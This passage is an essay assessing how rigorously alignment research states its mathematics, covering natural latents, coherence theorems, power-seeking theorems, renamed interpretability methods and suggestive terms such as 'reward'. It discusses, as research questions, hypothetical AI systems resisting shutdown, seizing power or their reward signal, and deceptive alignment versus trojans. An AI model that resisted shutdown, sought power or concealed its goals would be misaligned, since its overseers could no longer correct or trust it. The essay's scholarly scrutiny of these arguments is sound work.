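The theorem requires that each observation determine the latent. An earlier, weaker definition required only that, once someone has seen one observation, the other adds almost nothing about the latent, which may remain uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents *stochastic* and the stricter kind *deterministic*. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, so they wanted a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. In April 2025 they offered a $500 prize for one. In August they posted their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), and expected it to be the foundation of nearly all their later work on the subject.

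In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe planning to try for the prize, then deciding instead to work through the published proof and tighten its bounds. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, and they spent several more days confirming it. The flawed step used a result that Wentworth and Lorell had published separately. In October 2025, Lorell acknowledged the error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credited Gillen and Harwood, and proved a version of the result that measures errors differently.

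This did not restore the larger theorem. The August post now opens with a note that one step was invalid and that Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it, followed by a link to a new proof from August 2026. A commenter on the new proof showed that the bound has to be on the *sum* of the errors. If the deterministic latent had to satisfy mediation at least as well as the stochastic one, its redundancy error could be larger by any factor. The main theorems in the 2025 paper use the strict definition and do not depend on the faulty step.

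By Romer's distinction, this was an error, not mathiness. Wentworth and Lorell had stated the claim precisely enough for two outsiders to find the step that failed, as Jenner, Lang and Chan had hoped when they asked for more formality. But finding it took the two several days, and they had chosen that proof for practice.

### Which objections remain?

The newer work meets some of the 2023 criticisms and turns others into stated assumptions.

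| Criticism in 2023 | After the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Theorems cover only infinite limits | Met, with error bounds for finite cases |
| Statements and proofs are too loose | Met for the main theorems |
| Results depend on the choice of variables | Now an explicit assumption that both agents divide the world the same way |
| Results ignore how minds encode information | Open, because a translation may exist and still be infeasible to compute |
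| No proof that abstractions are discrete or low-dimensional | Open |
| No proof that many minds learn the same abstractions | Open |

The theorem makes some progress on discreteness by showing that two natural latents for the same pair of observations determine each other, which rules out rival summaries of that pair. But it doesn't divide the summary into separate concepts or limit its size. For example, if the two observations are identical copies of a library, the natural latent is the whole library.

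The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also demanding. Wentworth and Lorell found that two agents' natural latents can contain very different information even when their predictions differ only slightly, though they had hoped to show that the latents would nearly match. Suppose Alice is certain that two random 1,000-bit files are identical, while Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of this and that otherwise the files are unrelated. By Wentworth and Lorell's measure, Alice's predictions differ from Bob's by about 20 bits, but her natural latent is the whole 1,000-bit file and his is practically empty. With longer files, the gap between the latents grows while the difference in predictions stays at about 20 bits. Two minds that learned about the world separately will seldom agree exactly, so this limits what the theorem implies about real humans and AI systems.

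Wentworth and Lorell are careful about universality, the claim that drew attention to the agenda. They write that the convergence of different minds "wasn't the main focus" of their paper, and that "we should intuitively expect" systems with limited bandwidth to use natural latents often. As evidence of convergence, they cite other people's observations, such as how quickly children learn words and how similar the internal representations of different neural networks are.

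## What goes wrong when a theorem is invoked but not stated?

Wentworth's readers could compare his claims with a theorem on the same page. Many writers cite a theorem only by name, so readers have to look up its conditions in the original, and the conditions can get lost as one writer repeats another. This happened to two groups of results that people use to argue that advanced AI will be dangerous: "coherence theorems", which concern rational choice, and power-seeking theorems, which concern agents that maximise reward.

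### What the coherence theorems prove

According to the usual summary, the coherence theorems show that a clever opponent can exploit any agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility. Some alignment writers add that advanced AI systems will not let anyone exploit them. They conclude that such systems will maximise expected utility, and so will probably seek resources and resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem matches the summary.

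The result that writers cite most often comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain, and it uses four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
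- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Their theorem is not about exploitation. Thornley examined the other results people cite and found a gap in each. In the table, a strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

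| Result | What it establishes | What the usual summary adds |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences obey the axioms exactly when a utility function represents them | Exploitation |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, with the agent's probabilities also derived from its preferences | Exploitation |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | Exploitation and preferences |
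| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and only then | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | Agents whose preferences are not complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument for expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete, so the argument still has to justify that axiom.

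### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Suppose an AI system buys laptops and scores them out of 10 for speed and for battery life. It prefers one laptop to another only if the first is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Laptop A scores 8 for speed and 4 for battery life, A− is slightly slower, at 7 and 4, and B scores 3 and 9. The system prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between B and either of them.

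No utility function represents these preferences. A utility function would have to give A and B the same number, because the system prefers neither, and B and A− the same number for the same reason. A and A− would then have equal numbers, but the system prefers A to A−. Thornley calls the lack of preference between A and B a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, which a small improvement to either option would turn into a preference.

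A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Here, a trader offers B in exchange for A and, if the system accepts, offers A− in exchange for B:

| First offer: B for A | Second offer: A− for B | Final laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Never made | A |
| Accept | Refuse | B |
| Accept | Accept | A− |

Neither swap goes against the system's preferences, yet accepting both leaves it with A− when it could have kept A. But the system could also refuse either offer. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule, a system that has given up A for B refuses A− and ends with B, which it doesn't rank below A. It avoids exploitation even though no utility function represents its preferences.

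Thornley argues that the rule defeats every money pump against completeness. He also argues that an agent can follow the rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C, and the rule then forbids B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

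*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how the argument developed. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a money pump for completeness in 2022 and relied on completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms. Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's reply into a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences. Many decision theorists require only that someone could fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences coherently. For the laptops, adding the two scores would fill them, giving A and B 12 points each and A− 11.

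### Is it only a missing word?

Some commenters thought Thornley was using too narrow a definition when he denied in his title that there were any coherence theorems. They said von Neumann and Morgenstern's result obviously counts. One compared the title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the known ones don't cover every voting system. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result of the form "an agent that doesn't harm itself in sense X has property Y". Thornley answered that people could use the term however they liked, but that for any choice of X and Y, either no such theorem existed or it didn't support the conclusion about advanced AI.

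Rohin Shah supplied a theorem of the looser kind. Suppose an agent puts a price on every possible swap and never loses money overall on a series of swaps that ends where it began. If it would pay $1 to move from vanilla to strawberry and $1 to move from strawberry to chocolate, then it must demand at least $2 to go back to vanilla. Thornley accepted this as a theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out preferences that go in circles, which the laptop buyer does not have. Shah had already noted that the definition assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every swap.

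Shah also defended the summaries. He argued that an English description of a theorem always leaves out some assumptions, many of them hidden in the definitions, and that writers should mention the ones that matter to their readers. He also proposed a summary that he thought did describe a theorem: an agent with complete, transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. Thornley accepted it and agreed that summaries generally leave things out, but replied that writers could easily have given a correct one here by using that sentence.

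Shah and Thornley therefore agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether leaving out "complete" was a serious error. By Shah's own standard, Thornley has the better case. Decision theorists had doubted completeness for decades, so readers needed to see the assumption stated.

Shah thought the more important gap was the one he had described in 2018, that coherence alone doesn't give an AI goals. He wrote that the plausible arguments that an AI will have goals don't rely on coherence. Thornley agreed. This objection is more fundamental than the one about completeness, because restoring the missing word doesn't answer it.

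Another commenter argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour. An agent that remembers what it has turned down may look from outside as if its preferences were complete. In a single series of trades, an observer couldn't distinguish the laptop buyer from a system that liked A and B equally. The difference could show over many separate trials. The buyer might swap A for B in one trial and, in another that starts with B, swap B for A−, yet it would never swap A directly for A−. No fixed ranking of the three laptops fits all these choices. A utility function over whole histories would fit them, but such a function would fit any behaviour.

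### What depends on completeness

The axiom matters to Thornley because incomplete preferences might help people keep control of AI. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a formula for an agent that would do useful work and let people shut it down. Thornley argues that they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences. Such an agent will often care whether someone presses its shutdown button, which gives it a reason to interfere. An agent with a suitable gap in its preferences might not have that reason.

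*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives up an axiom to solve the shutdown problem, in this case continuity. Its robot ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above every other task, however much the other tasks are worth. Let X be obeying and doing the other work well, Y obeying and doing it badly, and Z disobeying. The robot prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Under continuity, some gamble between X and Z must be better than Y, but for this robot even a one-in-a-billion chance of Z makes the gamble worse than Y. A proof that assumes continuity therefore excludes a robot that designers would have reason to build.

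Incomplete preferences can still be represented mathematically. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), which concerns choices in quantum settings, replaces the single utility function with a family of them. In the simple case of the laptop buyer, one function measures speed and another measures battery life, and the buyer prefers a laptop only when neither function ranks it lower. The paper quotes the economist Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and that it is hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality.

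None of this establishes that advanced AI *will* have incomplete preferences. Thornley's critics asked for a plausible example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences, and some expected training or reflection to make them complete. Both sides are predicting how systems will develop, and the theorems cannot settle which prediction is right.

### Counting reward functions

The power-seeking theorems do exist in the form people cite. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions. The paper appeared at a major conference in 2021. In its model, the agent is always in one of finitely many states, and its next state depends on its action and sometimes also on chance. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy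 collects as much reward as possible.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the central idea with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with an apple or a cherry. Take the rewards 10, 5 and 0 and assign them to the three endings in every possible way:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Optimal choice |
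|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Survival is optimal in four of the six cases. The proof is that whenever death is the best ending, swapping its reward with a fruit's makes survival best. If there were 99 ways to survive and all the rewards were different, survival would be optimal in 99% of the arrangements of the rewards.

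The general theorems have the same structure. Suppose the possible futures that one action leads to include a relabelled copy of those that another action leads to. Then, under certain conditions on how the two sets are separated, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

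Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state across many reward functions, excluding the reward for already being there. They show that this definition alone doesn't imply that optimal policies seek power. In one of their examples, with rewards drawn at random, an action leads to more power than its alternative (0.75 against 0.67) but is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour.

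"Most" refers to a count of rearrangements. The paper warns in a footnote that this count weights every rearrangement equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others. If a designer deliberately gives the highest reward for switching off, the designer has chosen one of the top two rows of the table, and the four rows below don't affect what that agent will do.

Turner and colleagues write that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. In the same discussion, they suggest that people may be unable to deactivate a misbehaving agent, and they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Although they label this a conjecture, readers can remember it more easily than the theorem's conditions.

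### From optimal policies to trained systems

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training the theorems concern, uses reward as a signal for adjusting a neural network. The trained network may be far from optimal and may not pursue reward at all. A citation can leave out both points without misquoting the theorem. *Institutional AI* (2026) quotes the result almost verbatim, including "optimal policies", but under a heading about why capable systems develop self-preservation goals. It also repeats a review's explanation that the systems of the time showed no clear cases of fully intentional power-seeking probably because they were not sophisticated enough, not because the theory's predictions were wrong. The theorem of Turner and colleagues, at least, makes no prediction about those systems.

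*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the same theorem more carefully. It lists the assumptions, limits the claim to settings where someone has proved or measured power-seeking, and leaves open whether trained frontier models internally represent shutdown as a cost.

Turner and Tadepalli had tried to narrow the gap in 2022 by removing the assumption of optimality. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can always redirect it from the first set to the second. If n distinct rearrangements each do this, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The settings can be rewards, as in Pac-Man, or something unrelated to goals. In one of their examples, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and survives otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to survival. An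 agent that dies whatever its settings is not retargetable.

The range of examples shows that the theorem is general, but also how little "seeking" has to involve. A procedure that ignores reward and picks Pac-Man's ending at random also meets the condition. It usually picks an ending in which Pac-Man survives because there are more ways to survive, but it isn't aiming for survival.

To apply the theorem to training, one has to show that training is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an agent must explore many rooms. An early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards cannot redirect it to the others. Better explorers can be redirected, and they expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable. In a passage about the real world that they mark as speculation, they suggest that highly capable agents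 may pursue goals represented inside them, and that different rewards may instil different goals. If so, they write, most reward functions would train agents that tend to seek power.

A footnote on page two also states the assumption on which this depends. Turner and Tadepalli explain that they use "reward function" loosely, as though reward functions reasonably described a trained agent's goals, and they cite Turner's own argument that reward changes a network without necessarily making reward its goal. In the conclusion, however, they write that the theory suggests sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power over the world, and they mention neither the footnote nor the speculation. A reader who skips to the conclusion will therefore take away a stronger claim than the paper supports.

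Later theorems relax other assumptions. According to *The Veto Variable*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue formally that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the goals compatible with its training. This comes closer to trained systems, but it requires an assumption about which of those goals the agent learns. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the earlier theorems assume rewards that add up over time and a lot about the agent's situation. It gives a more abstract treatment with three definitions of instrumental convergence (the idea that the same means, such as power, serve many different ends) and several definitions of power. The degree to which power counts as a convergent means depends on the definitions used. These results still concern which means would serve an agent's goals, and they don't establish which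 goals training produces.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents with many different goals to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems concern something weaker, such as keeping options open or avoiding shutdown. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

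His newer version of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), keeps an example called Dreamland. A robot can shut down or enter one of two workrooms and stay there. Its designer replaces shutdown with five harmless states in which the robot counts different numbers of sheep. The robot can move between these states but never leave them. If the seven possible endings all have different rewards, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in five out of every seven arrangements. The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown now implies that they tend to choose Dreamland.

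Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see little difference between five ways of counting sheep and being off, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which is the more damaging one. A defender can reply that a machine with goals in the outside world can seldom achieve them while switched off, so it would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. That is reasonable, but the argument relies on the machine's goals, and the number of states adds nothing to it.

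Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about an agent with fixed rewards by counting rearrangements of those rewards. A person who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values would favour harming her, but nobody infers that a decent person is likely to harm her. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad accepts that this may be true but wants an argument for it.

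His case is weaker when he argues that badly misaligned goals are unlikely. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sound moral reasons. That is evidence that the model can recognise the right answer in conversation, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task with real power.

### Turner's change of mind

In a forum discussion with Turner, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, made the most direct criticism of the focus on optimal policies. Ngo argued that in anything like the real world, an optimal policy would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. Such a policy resembles a cheat sheet more than a skill, so studying it could mislead people about systems that learn. He added that the goals agents learn may be very different from the space of possible reward functions. For example, neural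 networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan for outcomes.

Turner defended the theorems as a simplified first step, like a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere. Ngo replied that this sphere had infinite weight, and that the model's predictions came from the infinity. Turner countered that you can often predict what a capable agent won't do without knowing exactly what it will do, just as he could predict that Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him win at chess in two moves.

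Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work far less impactful. He did not withdraw the mathematics, and he still thinks the theorems are interesting for understanding the goals that a trained system represents internally and uses in its planning, but not for understanding optimal policies for a reward function. This narrower claim depends on whether trained systems have such goals and how training distributes them.

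The two disputes therefore need different evidence. A single agent with incomplete preferences refutes the usual summary of the coherence theorems, and adding one assumption corrects it. But whether a trained model resists being switched off would neither confirm nor refute the power-seeking theorems, because they count possible reward functions and don't predict which goals training will produce. Anyone who cites them as a forecast needs evidence about those goals from experiments on trained models.

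## When is a new name only a new name?

A theorem's name can hide its conditions, and an ordinary technical term can mislead too. *Renaming* presents an existing idea under a new term without crediting its source, so the work looks newer than it is. A *suggestive name*, such as "location" in Romer's example, has an everyday meaning that implies more than its formal definition does, which can make a result seem stronger than it is. A new term is harmless if the writer credits the source, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did when they tied their off-switch game to the old theorem about the value of information.

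### Casper's charge

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in a series of forum posts that AI safety researchers working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. He described them as a small, closely connected group whose members sometimes advised newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature. Only four of the 21 subsections in an interpretability survey he had co-written drew significantly on the group's work.

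Replying to comments as scasper, Casper wrote that the problem went beyond missing citations, because a separate line of research was causing confusion and duplicated work. He said the difference in vocabulary had confused and limited him.

*Activation patching*, *causal tracing* and *interchange intervention* are a small case of one idea with several names, but a clearer one than Casper's own examples, which need closer inspection. All three names refer to the same method, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. Researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, add that an influential guide credited the method to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

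### Superposition and disentanglement

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them *polysemantic*. Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this happens because of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being written in German) than it has neurons. Casper argued that work on superposition largely repeated work on *entanglement*, a term that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had used since 2012. He also pointed to a 2016 paper that had already used "polysemous" and "superposition" for representations of words.

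In a *disentangled* representation, each number tracks one factor that varies in the data, such as the lighting in a picture. Suppose there are two independent factors, a and b, which follow the same bell curve, and that two neurons carry

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Neurons u and v each respond to both factors, a and b, so the representation is entangled. But u and v, like a and b, are independent and follow the same bell curve, so nobody can tell from the data alone which pair is the real factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that disentanglement without labels is impossible in general unless researchers make assumptions about both the models and the data. Their longer paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that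 it may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that researchers can exploit with suitable assumptions.

For superposition, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, uses a small network that compresses a list of features f into fewer numbers x and then tries to recover them:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the smallest case, two features share one neuron. Setting W = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives x = f₁ − f₂:

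| f₁ | f₂ | x | Recovered f₁ | Recovered f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron stores both features perfectly unless they occur together. If the features are independent and each occurs in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one input in 10,000, but if each occurs in half of inputs, they occur together in one in four. Superposition is therefore useful mainly when features are rare.

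Polysemanticity and superposition overlap but are not the same. In the bell-curve example, both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are only two features for two neurons, and rotating the axes undoes the mixing. Rotation can't help in the toy network, which has two features but only one axis. Elhage and colleagues likewise note that a code can be spread across every neuron without superposition.

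The difference affects which tools work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard methods for simplifying a network's activity cannot find more directions than there are dimensions. Researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to re-express the activity as a few active items from a much longer list.

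### Circuits and program synthesis

Another of Casper's examples was circuit analysis, in which researchers guess what algorithm a part of a network implements and then test the guess. He argued that the guessing resembles *program synthesis*, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. That field already had textbooks on why the search is hard to scale. Casper therefore expected that explaining toy networks by hand would help little in understanding large ones, and that researchers would have to automate the guessing.

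A commenter replied that circuit analysis might require program synthesis, but that this was far from obvious and "reinventing" was much too strong a word. They added that toy problems have often led to theories that help with real ones, which Casper found plausible but vague. Another commenter thought it normal for groups to use different terms, and harmful only if isolation wastes effort. They asked for specific cases of someone claiming an existing result as new, and considered even starting from scratch a useful part of scholarship. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive, but asked what anyone had gained from it in the case of superposition.

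Researchers have since openly combined circuit analysis with program synthesis. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) introduced an automated method that turns simple algorithms learned by networks into Python code. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a separate language model write short programs to predict each head's attention pattern, at a cost of about $150. On simple stories, the best program's pattern overlapped with the real one by an average of 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in the larger Llama-3B.

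They then replaced the heads in the models with the programs. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text, rose by as little as 16% on average. Replacing fewer than a tenth of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000%. But in one model, TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them, so some of the early successes involved heads that mattered little to its performance. The results support Casper's advice to borrow from the older field, but they don't show that circuit researchers had merely renamed it.

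### How far have the literatures joined?

The history of the word "mechanistic" helps explain the split. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight which pixels influenced an image classifier. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this approach was new in computer vision. But when it moved to language models in 2021, language researchers had already been studying interpretability for about five years and had held a workshop on it since 2018. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums that many established researchers didn't read.

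Saphra and Wiegreffe found four current meanings of "mechanistic interpretability": research into causal mechanisms, any research into a model's internals, work by the newer community, and all interpretability research. The last two no longer describe a method. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the newer community for often rediscovering known results, but also credit it with the field's popularity and with discoveries that went beyond earlier work.

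The two groups have since moved closer. Sharkey and colleagues, who include Casper and researchers from Anthropic and universities, use "mechanistic" in a technical sense in their review and cite work from 1981 for the idea that representations need not line up with single neurons. They also concede that "feature" has no satisfactory formal definition and that superposition may be only a useful assumption. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) translates patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods into one mathematical language of cause and effect.

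*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied measures from the older field of disentanglement research to sparse autoencoders. Most learned features responded to only one concept, such as tense or sentiment, but each concept was generally spread over about ten features. Changing the feature most closely tied to one concept often affected other concepts too. Evaluating one concept at a time would not have revealed these side effects.

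### Wishful mnemonics

Suggestive names are an old problem in AI. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) warned colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", which Paine (2009), summarizing the paper, explains as labels for what programmers would like a program to do instead of what it does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements part of understanding. An alternative was a name that describes the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. He admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

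Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the power-seeking theorems, applied this advice to alignment in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). His list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "reward". He estimated that such words had led him to misdirect about 3,000 hours of work.

"Reward" is a good word to test, since in reinforcement learning it is only a training signal. Call it G0034, and suppose a network chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise. Under one of the simplest training rules, the average change in the log-odds of A, a measure of how strongly the network leans towards it, is

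αp(1 − p)(G_A − G_B)

Here α is the size of the training step, and G_A and G_B are the values of G0034 that follow actions A and B. If α is 1 and G_A is 1 higher than G_B, the change is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. If the network never tries A, the change is zero, however high G_A is.

| Claim with "reward" | Claim with G0034 | Does it follow from the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes rewarded actions more common | Actions followed by a higher G0034 become more common, if the network tries them | Yes, on average |
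| The agent will keep doing what earned reward | The network will act the same way in new situations | Only with an assumption about how it generalises |
| The agent wants reward | The network represents G0034 and plans to raise it | No |
| The agent will take control of its reward | The network will take over the computer that produces G0034 | No |

The bottom two claims may still be true of some trained networks, but the word "reward" makes it easy to forget that they need separate evidence.

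A commenter on Turner's essay argued that one detailed case for AI risk would still work after this substitution, because its author could write "thing that resulted in reinforcement" throughout. Turner disagreed, saying that without the word it is harder to justify favouring one guess about an AI's long-term goals over others. The table is consistent with both views, because an author can state the hypothesis in neutral terms but then has to argue for it.

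Turner also claimed that much of the case for AI accidents comes down to "subtle word games". The commenter replied that evidence of misleading words is only weak evidence for this larger claim. The commenter is right, because Turner's list doesn't show how any particular argument depends on a word.

Another reader preferred criticising arguments to criticising vocabulary, since people can use "expectation" for a weighted average without imagining a mind that expects things. Turner answered that he had usually talked to people before concluding that they were confused. One reader warned that neutral labels can also mislead, because replacing "agent" with "trained by reinforcement learning" may give the impression that we have settled what an agent is. Another reader suggested asking for a concrete example, which avoids that problem.

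The same dispute has reached experiments on language models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues advise care with the word "deception", which requires that a system mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. *Position* (2026) recommends defining such terms by observable criteria and not attributing intent without evidence about the causal mechanism. *Trilemma* (2026) defends human-like vocabulary because attributing a goal to an AI agent halfway through a task helps predict what it will do in the rest of the task, and makes no claim about mental states. This is a reasonable defence of using the word "goal" to forecast behaviour, since a researcher can check the forecasts, but it doesn't justify conclusions about what the agent would do in very different circumstances.

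Labels for a network's internal features need the same care. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that asking a model about itself activated features related to dangerous AI. The paper warns that this does not imply malicious goals, since the model might use such a feature to explain that it is harmless.

### A translation test

A reader can check whether a term is only a new name by listing the new vocabulary beside the closest older vocabulary and asking what researchers can state, prove or measure with the new terms that they could not with the old ones. The terms have to be matched by definition, because almost any two ideas look alike if the match is loose enough.

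| New vocabulary | Older vocabulary | What the new vocabulary adds |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Interchange intervention | Nothing, since the procedure is the same |
| Superposition | Entanglement | A comparison of the number of features with the number of dimensions |
| Circuit analysis | Program synthesis | A check of whether an explanation works inside the network |
| Deceptive alignment | Trojans | A claim about the reasoning behind the behaviour |

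Superposition passes the measurement test. Elhage and colleagues divide the number of neurons by the sum of the squared weights in W to get "dimensions per feature", which is 1/2 in the two-feature example. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares a newer measure with this one, although Elhage and colleagues did not intend theirs for general use.

Work on superposition uses proofs from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover long lists of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Recovering a list of n numbers, at most k of them non-zero, takes at least on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. Ignoring a constant factor, a million features that are each active 0.1% of the time would need about 6,900 dimensions, and about 46,000 if they were active 1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues use such a result to limit how many features a network can represent, and they cite its source.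 The theorem isn't new, but the word "entanglement" alone gave nobody a reason to apply it to neural networks.

The test should also run in the other direction. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem and the measures Mueller and colleagues borrowed both come from the disentanglement literature. A researcher who knew only the word "superposition" could miss them, which is the harm Casper described.

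Treating two terms as equivalent can also hide a difference between them. *Deceptive alignment* means that an AI behaves well in training while concealing different goals. A *trojan* is a hidden behaviour that someone implants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data, and that a particular cue triggers. Casper said that detecting and fixing deceptive alignment is almost the same technical problem as detecting and fixing trojans. A commenter objected that deception depends on the system's reasoning and need not produce a sharp change in behaviour. For example, a model that prints an insult whenever it sees a code word has a trojan but isn't deceiving anyone. Catching this model would show that a method can find behaviour tied to a cue, but researchers would need a separate test to learn whether it can find deception.

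## When is loose early mathematics worth having?

A strict reader could reject almost any young theory for its vague definitions and suggestive names. Early calculus would have failed such a review. To find the slope of y = x², mathematicians in the seventeenth century took a tiny step h along the curve and divided the rise by the step:

((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h

Early users of calculus found the slope of x² by taking a small step h and dividing the change in x² by h, which gives 2x + h. They then dropped h and kept 2x. The philosopher George Berkeley complained in 1734 that they needed h not to be zero when they divided by it, and to be zero when they dropped it. Mathematicians repaired the definition in the nineteenth century, using limits. By then people had relied on calculus for well over a century, because they could check its answers without settling what h was. At x = 3, for example,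 a step of 0.1 gives 6.1 and a step of 0.001 gives 6.001, which approaches the calculus answer of 6.

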